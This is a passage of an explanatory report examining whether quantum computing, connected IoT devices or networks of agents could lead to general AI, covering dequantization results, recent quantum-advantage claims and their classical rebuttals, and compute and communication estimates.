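Suppose a customer has given four films scores of 1, 2, 4 and 2. Two qubits have four amplitudes, so they can hold the list. The squares of the amplitudes must add up to 1. The squares of the scores add up to 25, so dividing each score by 5 gives amplitudes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4.

To prepare this state, the computer starts with both qubits at 0 and performs three rotations. The first splits the total of 25 into 5 for the first two films and 20 for the last two. The second splits the 5 into 1 and 4, and the third splits the 20 into 16 and 4. The computer needs all three because each angle carries information about the scores that the others do not.

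In general, loading N unrelated numbers this way takes N − 1 rotations. A million scores fit in 20 qubits but take about a million rotations to load. Even if the algorithm then finishes in 20 steps, the total is still about a million steps, no better than a classical method that reads the list once.

Some applications don't need to load the numbers because the computer can calculate them from a formula. Aaronson's example is calculating how a smooth object scatters electromagnetic waves. For ordinary data, researchers usually assume a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer look up many stored numbers in superposition. Filling the memory would still take about N steps, but the computer could then use it many times. Nobody has built a large QRAM. Aaronson adds that a QRAM must work without a separate processor for each stored number, since that many ordinary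 processors working in parallel could solve the equations about as fast.

### A shop with a hundred million customers

Kerenidis and Prakash (2016), in *Quantum Recommendation Systems*, found a practical task that seemed to avoid all these problems. An online shop might have m = 100 million customers and n = 1 million products. Its table of who likes what would have 100 trillion entries, most of them unknown. Kerenidis and Prakash assumed, as is common in classical systems, that each customer's row is roughly a mixture of a small number k of basic rows, each representing a pattern of taste.

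A typical classical system computes the basic rows in advance. When a customer arrives, it compares the customer's known preferences with those rows and picks a product, which takes about n · k steps, or ten million if k is 10.

In the quantum version, the computer loads the customer's known preferences as amplitudes, keeps only the part that fits the main patterns, and measures the result. The measurement gives one product, and products with higher predicted scores are more likely to come up. The shop needs only one good suggestion, so it doesn't matter that it can't read the whole list. Kerenidis and Prakash also designed a data structure that allows fast loading and takes only a few steps to update after each new rating. The running time grows as a power of k times a power of log(mn), and for this shop log(mn) is only about 47 (in base 2).

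In *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018), John Preskill called the quantum recommendation algorithm a significant speed-up for a real-world application of machine learning, but noted that nobody had a convincing argument that a classical computer couldn't do the same. Tang had been trying to prove that it couldn't, and those failed attempts led to the classical algorithm in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018).

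### How sampling replaced superposition

Tang's key observation was about how Kerenidis and Prakash stored the data. For the four films, they use a small tree with the squared scores 1, 4, 16 and 4 in the bottom row, the sums 5 and 20 in the middle row, and 25 at the top. These are exactly the numbers needed to set the quantum computer's three rotations.

An ordinary computer can use the same tree to pick a film at random. Starting from the top, it goes to the right-hand pair with probability 20/25 and then to the third film with probability 16/20. It therefore picks the third film 64% of the time, as often as measuring the quantum state would. So a shop that can use this tree to load its data quickly into a quantum computer can also draw samples quickly on an ordinary one.

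Tang's algorithm uses such samples at every stage:

1. The computer draws a limited number of customers, favouring those whose rows have large entries, and then a limited number of products from their rows. How many it needs depends on k and the required accuracy, but not on the size of the shop.
2. It works out the main patterns in this small table. After rescaling, they approximate the main patterns in the full table.
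3. It estimates how closely the current customer's scores match those of each sampled customer.
4. From the matches and the patterns, it calculates a weight for each sampled customer. The current customer's predicted scores are the weighted sum of the sampled customers' rows, but the computer never writes out this sum.
5. It proposes a product from one of the sampled rows, then accepts or rejects it with a probability that corrects for the difference between that row and the weighted sum. It repeats this until it accepts one.

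The matching in step 3 shows why the number of products doesn't matter. Say a second customer scored the same films 2, 0, 3 and 1. The usual measure of how well the two lists match, the inner product, is 1×2 + 2×0 + 4×3 + 2×1 = 16. To estimate it, the computer draws films from the first customer's tree and averages the ratio of the second customer's score to the first's. The ratios 2, 0, 0.75 and 0.5 come up 4%, 16%, 64% and 16% of the time, so they average 0.64. Multiplying by 25 gives 16. A few thousand draws give a decent estimate, whether the lists have four entries or a million.

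The running time of Tang's algorithm, like that of the quantum algorithm, grows only logarithmically with the size of the table, so Kerenidis and Prakash's method offers no exponential speed-up. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) attributes the quantum algorithm's apparent advantage to its assumptions about the input. Researchers now call matching a quantum algorithm with a classical one in this way "dequantization".

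Tang's algorithm was impractical. Its running time includes a factor of roughly k¹²/ε¹², where ε is the allowed error. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, this factor is 10²⁴, far more than the ten million steps of the ordinary method. Tang suspected that the true exponents were much smaller, but acknowledged that using the algorithm directly was infeasible. The approach also assumes that the shop already knows a fixed fraction of everyone's preferences, which Tang considered impractical.

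### What remains of the advantage

Later work lowered the exponents and showed how much of a quantum advantage remains. For linear equations with fixed accuracy and condition number, a quantum computer needs about ρ look-ups in the stored data and the best classical sampling methods need about ρ⁴, where ρ² is roughly the number of strong patterns in the matrix. Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, proved that no classical sampling method can do substantially better in the worst case. If ρ is 100, the quantum computer needs about 100 look-ups and the classical methods need up to 100 million.

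A fourth-power gain is much more likely to be useful on early quantum computers than a quadratic one. But Chakrabarti and colleagues constructed the hard matrices specially for the proof, and they assume that the data are already in a suitable memory. The paper is also a recent preprint. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found its main result, and the human authors then checked it.

Tang's approach works only when a few patterns dominate. In a sparse system of a billion equations whose eigenvalues are all about the same size, ρ² is about a billion and ρ⁴ about 10¹⁸, so sampling would take far too long. HHL could still be fast if the computer can load the data. Harrow and colleagues also gave good reason to think that no classical algorithm can match HHL in general. Any quantum computation can be rewritten as a sparse system of equations, so a classical algorithm that solved all such systems as quickly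 as HHL could also factor large numbers efficiently. However, Aaronson points out that these systems are extremely artificial, and that the speed-up arguably comes from the quantum algorithm encoded in them.

Sampling also works poorly for comparing one list with the Fourier transform of another, which rewrites the second list as a sum of waves. Each entry of the transform depends on every entry of the original list, so a few samples give little information about it. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proved that a classical computer needs at least about √n/log n steps for random lists of length n, while a quantum computer needs only about log n. This advantage, too, disappears if the quantum computer can't load the lists quickly.

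### Quantum circuits that learn

Other researchers have tried to build something closer to a neural network. They design a quantum circuit with adjustable rotation angles, run it on an example and measure the output. An ordinary computer then changes the angles to reduce the error, and the process repeats. These circuits can be much shorter than HHL's, which makes them attractive for today's machines.

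The computer decides how to change an angle by estimating the slope of the error, which is how much the error changes when the angle changes slightly. In large circuits that scramble their qubits thoroughly, the slope is nearly zero almost everywhere. This problem, called a barren plateau, can make training by gradient descent useless, according to Grigoryan's lecture notes *Quantum machine learning* (2026).

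In a typical case, the slope shrinks as 1/√(2ⁿ) for n qubits, to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for 50 qubits. Each run gives a random result, and the average of M runs has an error of about 1/√M, so detecting a slope that small takes about 10¹⁵ runs. At a million runs a second, adjusting one angle once would take over 30 years.

Designers can avoid barren plateaus, for example by keeping the circuit shallow or giving it a special symmetry. But Marco Cerezo and colleagues found that ordinary computers can often simulate the circuits that avoid them. The restrictions that keep the slopes large also tend to confine the calculation to a part of the space of 2ⁿ amplitudes small enough for a classical computer to track. There may be exceptions, such as a circuit that starts from unusually good angles. So showing that a circuit can be trained is not enough to show that it needs a quantum computer.

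### The case for quantum machine learning

Spiropulu and Neven predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by the time it turns one hundred. Their best evidence concerns data from quantum experiments. In 2022 researchers from Google, Caltech, Harvard and elsewhere showed that a quantum computer could learn some properties of quantum states from exponentially fewer examples than any method that measures each state separately and analyses the records classically. Better classical algorithms cannot close this gap, because the separate measurements lose the information. The team also demonstrated the effect on an existing noisy processor. But the result applies to data that arrive as quantum states, and text, photographs and computer code are already classical. To use it on the outside world, engineers would need sensors that can pass quantum states to the computer intact.

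Quantum computers could also simulate molecules and materials to produce training data for ordinary AI. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* argues that an AI could learn from such simulations and then make efficient predictions by itself. This could plausibly help chemistry if ordinary methods can't already supply good enough data, but it would bring AGI sooner only if a shortage of data about molecules were holding AGI back.

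Spiropulu and Neven also describe an algorithm for training certain wide and deep neural networks. They estimate that classical training with n examples, n adjustable weights and t passes through the data takes about t · n² steps, while the quantum method would take about n + t · log n. For a trillion examples and ten passes, that is about 10²⁵ steps for classical training and 10¹² for the quantum method. The estimate assumes a large QRAM that works with error correction, and they say it is still unclear how to build one at reasonable cost. Reading out a trillion trained weights would also remove the exponential advantage, though a smaller one might remain.

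They claim less for generative tasks, such as producing images. They say quantum image generators could work with probability distributions that classical computers can't represent, but on whether this matters in practice, they write, "We don't know yet." It would matter only if those distributions helped make something people want, and ordinary models already produce convincing pictures without them.

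For large classical datasets, Neven is also a co-author of the boldest recent claim. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, replace QRAM with a method called quantum oracle sketching. The computer receives one randomly chosen piece of data at a time, uses it to rotate the quantum state very slightly, and discards it. After enough data, the small rotations add up to nearly the same operation that a QRAM look-up would have performed. The number of samples needed is roughly

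M ≈ N · Q² / ε

where N is the size of the dataset, Q is the number of look-ups the algorithm makes and ε is the total error allowed. With a million entries, 100 look-ups and an error of 0.1, M is about 10¹¹, so the computer has to see each entry about 100,000 times.

Zhao and colleagues proved that a small quantum computer can use this method to solve linear equations, sort items into two classes and reduce data to its main pattern. A classical machine with much less memory than the size of the problem can't do the same from the same number of samples, however long it computes. In simulations using film reviews and data on gene activity in single cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits replaced up to about a million times as many stored numbers.

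This saves memory rather than time. A million times 60 numbers, at four bytes each, take up about 240 megabytes, far less than a phone can hold. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory for the data would take a comparable time and might be faster in practice. The advantage would matter only for streams of data too large to store, and the theorems also require the data to be sparse and to meet other conditions.

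Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, examined what the method would need on real machines. The quantum state has to survive until all the data has streamed in, and the controller has to feed new data into a computation that is already running. Markidis therefore tried a version that builds the data into the circuit beforehand, and used it to match DNA sequences. It needed relatively few samples, but the circuits were still too deep for current quantum computers. Building the data in beforehand also gives up the guaranteed saving in memory.

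### Whether any of this covers language models

The physicist Chad Orzel (2025) argues in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI* that it is a mistake to connect quantum computing with AI. Quantum computers, he says, speed up only problems with a special structure and would run most other programs extremely slowly. AI and quantum mechanics both involve a lot of linear algebra, but he sees no clear sign that AI involves the kind that quantum computers speed up. He advises readers to stop listening to anyone who calls quantum computing the key to AI.

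Orzel's rule for dismissing people is too sweeping, because Chakrabarti and colleagues have proved a quantum advantage for some linear algebra, and quantum simulations could supply useful data. But Orzel is right about the burden of proof. Anyone who claims that quantum computers will speed up language models has to identify the calculation and show that all of it gets faster, including loading the data and reading out the result.

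None of the results described here shows that a quantum computer could run a language model faster. To run a language model, a computer multiplies lists of numbers by large matrices of learned parameters, layer after layer, and applies a nonlinear function between the multiplications. HHL solves equations, and the low-rank methods work only when a few patterns dominate. Quantum operations are also linear, so for each nonlinear step the computer would have to measure its state and load it again, or use an approximation whose overhead could build up over dozens of layers. Text generation resembles recommendation in that the final output is a single token drawn from a probability distribution, so the rest of the distribution doesn't have to be read out, but this meets only one of Aaronson's four conditions.

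The results on training are no closer. Spiropulu and Neven's example covers a special class of networks and depends on a type of memory that does not exist. They also suggest that quantum links could reduce the communication between data centres that train a model together. However, the proofs they cite concern particular learning problems, and no one has shown the saving for a complete language model. Zhao and colleagues mention next-word prediction as one thing a machine might learn from a stream of data, but their theorems do not cover it.

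## Quantum computers of 2024 to 2026 measured against AI workloads

Even a quantum algorithm with a proven advantage is useful only if a machine can finish it before errors spoil the answer. *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification* (Barron, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) reports a median error rate of 0.15% per two-qubit operation on an IBM processor. At that rate, a calculation with 10,000 such operations would run without a fault about three times in ten million attempts. Many useful algorithms are far longer. *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (Ivezic, 2026) cites an estimate that breaking a common form of encryption would take billions of operations on about 1,400 logical qubits.

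### Error correction and Google's Willow

The simplest way to protect an ordinary bit is to store it three times and take a majority vote. If each copy flips with a probability of 1%, the vote is wrong only when at least two copies flip, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Quantum computers need a subtler method, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied and measuring a qubit destroys its superposition. Engineers therefore build each logical qubit from a group of physical qubits, some of which check whether their neighbours are still consistent with each other without revealing what those neighbours store. A program called a decoder uses the pattern of failed checks to work out which errors probably occurred.

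The checks also introduce errors, so enlarging the code makes the logical qubit more reliable only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, roughly 1% for the widely used surface code. Above that threshold, a larger code adds more errors than it removes.

In December 2024 Google reported in *Nature* that its 105-qubit chip, Willow, was below the threshold. A surface code of distance d (a measure of how many errors it takes to fool the decoder) needs 2d² − 1 physical qubits. Google's researchers tested distances of 3, 5 and 7, and found that each step divided the logical error rate by Λ = 2.14. At distance 7 the rate was 0.143% per round of checks, and the logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. If the trend continues, the error rate at distance d is

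ε_d = ε₇ / Λ^((d − 7)/2)

and an error rate of one in a million requires distance 27, or 1,457 physical qubits for one logical qubit. Willow also only stored its logical qubit and did not calculate with it.

Google's next major result, Quantum Echoes (October 2025), used Willow's physical qubits without error correction. The chip ran a circuit forward, disturbed one qubit, ran the circuit backward and measured how the disturbance had spread. The hardest circuits used 65 qubits and took about 2.1 hours each. Google estimated that the supercomputer Frontier would need 3.2 years, about 13,000 times as long. That estimate covers only the classical methods Google considered. The experiment produces a number that another quantum computer could check, which makes it easier to trust than a list of random samples. A companion experiment used echoes to study the shapes of two molecules, with 15 and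 28 atoms, but conventional computers could have done those calculations.

### What IBM computed

On 30 July 2026 IBM (2026) announced that quantum computing was "firmly in the quantum advantage era". The most explicit claim of quantum advantage came in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, by Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) from IBM and the University of Chicago. Their quantum computer ran a partly random circuit and output strings of bits, with the circuit determining the probability of each string. The task has no practical use, but researchers expect it to be hard for ordinary computers.

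The result is hard to check because an ordinary computer cannot verify the output of a circuit it cannot simulate. Martiel and colleagues started with a circuit made only of Clifford gates, a restricted set of operations that ordinary computers can simulate quickly. They used extra qubits to check for errors and discarded every run in which a check failed, keeping about one in 2,600. They could then measure how closely the quantum state in the remaining runs matched the intended one. This measure, called fidelity, runs from 0 to 1, and the remaining runs had a fidelity of 0.38.

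Martiel and colleagues next added T gates, small rotations that make simulation much harder, but only in places where the checks could not detect them, so the same checks still caught the same errors. IBM's hardware carries out a T gate by shifting the reference for later control pulses, which adds no noise. Errors harmless to the Clifford circuit might still damage the harder one, but simulations indicated that this would lower its fidelity by at most about 0.01. They concluded with 95% confidence that the harder circuit's fidelity was at least 0.349. This bound depends on assumptions about the device's noise, but they are weaker than those in earlier experiments of this kind.

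These figures come from a revised experiment with 64 data qubits, 12 check qubits and 314 T gates, which produced 1,389 samples in 14.5 minutes. The original version, announced in July, had 70 data qubits, 468 T gates and a certified fidelity of at least 0.284. IBM's researchers revised it because other researchers had found a way to simulate it on classical computers.

### How classical researchers replied

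The qubits in the original circuit formed an open line. A direct simulation would follow all 70 through time, which requires up to 2⁷⁰ numbers. *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, August 2026) instead describes a simulation that moves along the line from qubit to qubit. Any two neighbours interact only in every other layer, so the 70 layers contain 35 links between them, and the simulation needs to hold about 2³⁵ numbers, however many T gates the circuit contains. On 256 Nvidia H100 chips, Manabe and colleagues calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published outputs in 37.3 minutes. This undermined the claim of advantage, but the probabilities were consistent with IBM's fidelity estimate, confirming that the quantum computer had worked as described.

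IBM's researchers then joined the ends of the line into a ring, which makes this shortcut impractical. The revised preprint lists Manabe, Gu and Pan as co-authors. According to Exame's *Como a IBM checou o resultado de um cálculo quântico* (2026), it appeared in September, and another classical reply followed on 24 November.

That reply, *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), reports drawing 1,389 samples from the 64-qubit circuit on eight Nvidia H200 chips, with a certified fidelity of at least 0.908. This took 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer. The classical time leaves out queueing and some start-up, so the speeds were roughly equal, but the ordinary chips produced much better samples. Qiu and colleagues also sampled an earlier 70-qubit circuit in 21 minutes. Its designers had estimated that this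 would take up to 10²⁵ seconds classically.

Qiu and colleagues trace the weakness of the 64-qubit circuit to the way IBM verified it. T gates could go only where they would not affect the checks, and good checks leave few such places except near the end of the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the 73 layers. A T gate near the end has few layers left in which to affect other qubits, so it adds little to the computation needed to simulate the circuit.

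IBM's researchers have since posted a circuit with 35 T gates in its first 35 layers, which is beyond Qiu and colleagues' methods, but its certified fidelity is only 0.162. The advantage claim for this kind of circuit now rests mainly on that version, which classical researchers have had less time to challenge. Google's 2019 claim is a discouraging precedent. Google estimated that an ordinary computer would need 10,000 years for a task that its quantum chip finished in 200 seconds, but classical researchers eventually produced better samples in less time than the chip had taken.

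Two other preprints in IBM's July announcement studied models of physical systems. Both used error mitigation, which estimates a noiseless machine's output from additional runs. Leviatan, Watad and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation*, simulated a magnet under repeated pulses with up to 74 qubits and found that its oscillations weakened surprisingly slowly as the system grew. Leading classical approximations did not converge, even with 12,888 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer. Selected results matched those from Quantinuum's trapped-ion machines, so a fault peculiar to IBM's hardware is an unlikely explanation.

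Barron and colleagues used 56 qubits to measure an echo similar to Google's. Across five hardware and noise settings, the raw signals varied by a factor of two, but the corrected ones agreed to within 0.03. Ivezic points out that the corrected signals could agree this closely and still be far from the true answer. In a separate release, IBM (2026) said that no classical method had reliably covered the full range of this problem in eight months. Both experiments are better evidence of scientific usefulness than the sampling task, but they show only that the quantum computers outperformed the classical methods people had tried.

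Better classical algorithms can't overturn every quantum advantage. Gizmodo's *Researchers Claim First Unconditional Proof of Quantum Advantage* describes an experiment by Quantinuum and the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers, who call their result "provable and permanent", used 12 qubits for a task that would take a classical machine at least 62 bits of memory. The practical value is small, since phones have billions of bits.

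### Logical qubits and the roadmaps

IBM described the 70 data qubits in its original experiment as "logical qubits". Ivezic objects that the errors were only detected, because the computer discarded faulty runs instead of correcting the errors and continuing. Discarding faulty runs reduced the effective error rate of a two-qubit operation to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the physical rate, but Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot scale indefinitely.

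Quantinuum says that Helios, its 98-qubit machine launched in November 2025, has run 94 logical qubits with error detection and 48 with error correction. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how well each logical qubit is protected from errors. A distance-7 surface code would use nearly all of Helios's physical qubits to make one logical qubit.

Companies expect to build much larger machines soon. In plans published in 2025, IBM promised a computer called Starling for 2029, with 200 logical qubits and the capacity to run calculations of 100 million operations. Blue Jay would follow in 2033, with 2,000 logical qubits and calculations of a billion operations. Quantinuum also aimed for a fully fault-tolerant machine in 2029, and IonQ aimed for 40,000 to 80,000 logical qubits by 2030. Google's roadmap ends with a machine of a million physical qubits but gives no date for it.

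Even Starling would be tiny by the standards of AI. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters per token performs about 200 billion multiplications and additions to generate each token, which is 2,000 times as many operations as Starling is supposed to manage in an entire calculation. Starling's 200 logical qubits also could not store the parameters in a form it could read back. To be useful for such work, a quantum computer would need an algorithm with far fewer steps.

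### When a quadratic speed-up pays off

Grover's algorithm, the best-known general speed-up, searches N unsorted possibilities in about √N steps. Suppose a classical machine does r_c operations a second and a quantum one does r_q. The quantum machine wins when

√N / r_q < N / r_c, so N > (r_c / r_q)²

At the break-even point, both machines take

T = r_c / r_q²

An AI chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. This comparison assumes 10⁴ for a quantum computer, which is optimistic. One round of error checks on Willow takes 1.1 microseconds, and a logical operation typically takes about as many rounds as the code's distance, or some 30 microseconds at distance 27. A single multiplication requires many logical operations. At these rates, a quantum algorithm with a quadratic speedup breaks even on a job that takes the chip 10²² operations, which either machine would finish in 10⁷ seconds, or about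 116 days. For the quantum computer to be ten times faster, the job would have to be large enough to take it three years and the chip 32.

AI developers use many chips at once, and against a thousand chips the break-even time grows to about 317 years. Using a thousand quantum computers would not fully offset the speed the chips gain by working in parallel, because splitting a Grover search among that many machines makes it only about 32 times faster.

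Training a large language model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 12 days on 100,000 chips running at full speed. Nobody has shown that a quadratic speed-up could apply to the whole run, but even with one, the quantum computer would need 10¹³ steps, which would take about 32 years.

Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer reached a similar conclusion in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023). They compared a single graphics chip with a hypothetical quantum computer that had 10,000 logical qubits and a logical gate time of 10 microseconds, and asked which speed-ups would let the quantum computer win within two weeks. Quadratic speed-ups were not enough, so they recommended looking for at least cubic or quartic ones. At the rates used above, a cubic speed-up breaks even after about 32 seconds and a quartic one after half a second. They also concluded that slow input and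 output would limit quantum computers to problems with little data, such as chemistry, whereas AI training can use trillions of tokens.

Faster quantum hardware would greatly shorten the break-even time T, because r_q is squared in its formula. At a million operations a second, T would fall from 116 days to 17 minutes against one chip, and would be about 12 days against a thousand chips, which would make some long searches worthwhile. But a two-qubit gate on IBM's processor already takes only 96 nanoseconds, and each round of error checks needs several gates and a measurement. Most of a hundredfold gain would therefore have to come from running more operations in parallel or using more efficient codes, and faster classical chips would offset part of it.

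### Quantum data for training AI

Using quantum computers to produce chemistry or materials data for ordinary AI models partly avoids the loading problem, because the description of a molecule can be short even when the calculation is very difficult. The data would be most valuable where strong interactions between electrons make the usual classical approximations unreliable.

The low volume of data from quantum computers is an obstacle to using it to train AI models. In 2025 Meta and its partners released a dataset of more than 100 million molecular calculations, all from conventional computers. In Barron and colleagues' experiment, each setting of the disturbance took about 45 minutes of quantum processor time. A machine running at that pace all year would cover about 11,700 settings. This comparison understates the potential of quantum data, since one run can yield several measurements,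 and a small amount of very accurate data might correct a model trained on a large amount of cheaper data. But the quantum data would have to be better than anything a conventional computer could produce at similar cost.

An advantage over classical computers is hard to establish. Researchers claimed a "practical quantum advantage" after an IBM processor took 166 seconds to simulate the Fermi-Hubbard model, a simplified model of electrons in a material. *Fast classical simulation of ‘Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models’* (2026) reported that one graphics chip could calculate a single measured quantity in 51 seconds, and that at most 120 chips would be needed to calculate all 7,260 in under 166 seconds.

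One of the experiments that came closest to showing a quantum computer benefiting AI is a 2025 study in *Nature Biotechnology* on drugs that block the cancer-related protein KRAS. The researchers fed patterns from a 16-qubit circuit into an ordinary neural network that proposed molecules, then made 15 of the molecules and found two promising ones. The circuit did not calculate the chemistry, and a laptop can simulate 16 qubits because their state has only 65,536 amplitudes. No experiment yet appears to show an AI model improving because of data that only a quantum computer could supply.

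### AI that helps to build quantum computers

AI has already helped quantum computing in several ways, including decoding. AlphaQubit, a neural network that Google introduced in 2024, learned to infer errors by training on simulated data and then on measurements from an earlier Google chip. It made about 6% fewer errors than a very accurate but slow method, and 30% fewer than a faster standard one. But AlphaQubit was too slow for a superconducting computer, which produces new check results about every microsecond. If the decoder can't keep up, a backlog builds and the calculation stalls. A December 2025 preprint on its successor, AlphaQubit 2, reported decoding fast enough for codes up to distance 11.

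AI can also shorten the circuits. T gates are likely to be among the most demanding operations on an error-corrected computer, because preparing each one reliably takes extra qubits and time. AlphaTensor-Quantum, from Google DeepMind and the company Quantinuum, treats removing T gates as a game and uses reinforcement learning to find equivalent circuits with fewer of them. For some arithmetic circuits, it matched or improved on the best human designs. Language models now contribute to the theory too. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol found the main result on the remaining quantum advantage in linear algebra.

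These tools can't make up for poor hardware, and a decoder that makes 6% fewer errors won't bring a large machine years closer. But they already work, while no leading AI model depends on a quantum computer for its training. Conventional AI may also become general before Blue Jay is built, since the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system is October 2032 and Blue Jay is due in 2033. Even Blue Jay's billion operations per calculation would be far too few to train a language model by any known method.

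## The Internet of Things and groups of AI agents as sources of general intelligence

Unlike large quantum computers, connected devices already exist in large numbers. IoT Analytics (2026), a market research firm, counted 21.1 billion of them at the end of 2025, 13% more than a year earlier. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) gives almost the same figure and forecasts 48 billion by 2035. The total depends on what counts as a connection. Saunders (2026), in *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue*, puts the total at just over 4 billion, probably because that count leaves out most devices on home and office networks.

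Networked devices might contribute to general intelligence by supplying data, by supplying computing power, or by forming a network that is intelligent as a whole. Each possibility needs its own evidence. An electricity meter, for example, might supply good data but have too little computing power to be useful, and a network could in principle become intelligent without containing any meters.

### Data from sensors

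Two academic surveys mainly argue that AGI would improve networked devices, although their titles suggest that the devices could lead to AGI. In *Towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) in the Internet of Things (IoT)*, Dou, Ye and colleagues (2023) point out that engineers usually have to train a new model for each job, so a system that predicts pump failures can't interpret heart readings. A more general model could handle both, along with power grids, farms and traffic.

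Their standard for AGI is also low. They list eleven abilities, including perception, planning and emotion, and require human-like ability in "more than one" of them across a wide range of devices. They describe existing language models as AGI models, so in their sense of the term AGI already existed by 2023, without relying much on sensors.

*AGI Enabled Solutions For IoX Layers Bottlenecks In Cyber-Physical-Social-Thinking Space* (Khelloufi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) studies a broader "Internet of Everything" that also includes people and social groups. It proposes AGI as a remedy for noisy sensor data, incompatible network protocols and decisions made under uncertainty. The paper treats the large volume of data from devices as a problem for AGI to solve and does not present it as material for building AGI.

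Dou and colleagues come closer to the data idea. They describe devices that gather raw readings and send them to a data centre, where a large model could train on them. In 2023 they wrote that the potential of such models for device data was "largely unexplored".

Networked devices could produce a large volume of data, but much of it may contain little information. If 21 billion devices each sent a 100-byte reading every minute, they would produce about 3 petabytes a day, roughly 50 times the size of a training text of 15 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. But a thermostat that reports 20°C every minute for eight hours sends 480 readings that together contain hardly more information than one. Many devices also send very little data. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why the Internet of Things still matters for businesses*, reports that low-power cellular networks, which carry relatively small amounts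 of data, had reached a billion connections by the end of 2025. Cameras and cars produce much richer recordings, but these are often private, and developers can already train on a great deal of video from the internet.

Sensor data have improved models that interpret sensor readings. In 2024 Google researchers trained a model on up to 40 million hours of readings from wearable devices, such as heart rate and movement, collected from about 165,000 people. With more data and more parameters, the model got better at filling in missing readings and recognising activities. The researchers did not test whether its reasoning improved on other tasks. No published experiment appears to have shown that readings from connected devices improve a general model's performance on unrelated problems. The evidence therefore supports the claim that connected devices can contribute to AI for health and industrial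 monitoring, much as recordings of physical work support a similar claim about robots.

### Twenty-one billion small computers

Dou and colleagues call connected devices "destined to be the main carrier for future AI applications". This is a prediction about where people will use AI, and does not imply that the devices could train it. Advocates of decentralised training usually mean training on graphics cards, rather than on simple connected devices such as doorbells. Still, there are so many devices that their combined computing power is worth estimating.

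Suppose that 20 billion devices each perform a billion operations a second:

20 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

A data-centre cluster of 200,000 modern AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second in total, ten times as many as all the world's connected devices combined.

The assumed speed is a rough guess. It is far too high for an electronic shelf label, which Transforma Insights expects to be among the most numerous products by 2035, and too low for a modern car. IoT Analytics estimates that less than 1% of connected devices have a dedicated AI accelerator. If 200 million did, and each performed a trillion operations a second, those devices alone would match the 200,000 chips. So the combined computing power might be substantial, and the main difficulty is using it for a single model.

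Memory is one obstacle. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If each device can spare one megabyte, one copy of the model must be spread across 200,000 devices. Training takes several times more memory, because the devices must also store how each parameter should change.

Communication is a bigger problem. To process one token, a device holding a square block of 500,000 parameters does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, a total of a million operations, which takes a millisecond. It also has to receive about 700 numbers as inputs and send about 700 as results, or 2,800 bytes in all. Over a low-power radio link at 50 kilobits a second, the transfer takes about 0.45 seconds, so the device spends more than 99% of its time waiting.

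Faster links would help only partly. Transforma Insights finds that about 80% of devices use short-range connections such as Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and Zigbee, and Wi-Fi can easily carry this much data. But a language model computes its layers in order, so the delays between devices add up. If there are 100 layers and each handover across the internet takes 50 milliseconds, every token spends five seconds in transit. In training, the network could process many texts at once to keep devices busy while they wait, but each device would then have to store intermediate results for all those texts, and it doesn't have enough memory.

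Many devices also run on batteries. A typical coin cell holds about 2,400 joules. If a billion operations a second takes a tenth of a watt, a sensor working at that rate would drain a cell meant to last for years in less than seven hours. Devices plugged into the mains avoid this problem, but they would use about 100 times as much energy per operation as AI chips, even before counting their radios. At a tenth of a watt each, 20 billion devices would draw 2 gigawatts, while 200,000 AI chips at a kilowatt each would draw 0.2 gigawatts and do ten times as much work.

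### From the global brain to groups of agents

The idea that a network could become intelligent is older than the Internet of Things. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Free University of Brussels, has argued since the 1990s that people and computers joined by the internet are forming a "global brain". He and Johan Bollen proposed that links between web pages should grow stronger when people follow them and weaker when they don't, much as connections between neurons change with use. The web could then learn from its users without anyone directing it.

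In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses networks and organisations as one possible path to superintelligence. He expects better communication and institutions to make groups of people more capable. He also considers whether the internet could one day "wake up". He finds this more plausible as the result of many people spending years improving its search methods, protocols and software agents than as an accident.

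In both accounts, people do much of the network's thinking. A network that includes people can already do everything people can do, so its abilities are not evidence of artificial general intelligence. Connection alone is not enough, since the billions of devices in the present Internet of Things have produced nothing that resembles general reasoning. Supporters can reply that the devices are too simple or badly organised.

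To test the idea properly, researchers need to keep the members of a network the same and vary how they are connected. Nobody can do that with the internet, but it is fairly easy with AI agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as a web search, reads the result and chooses what to do next.

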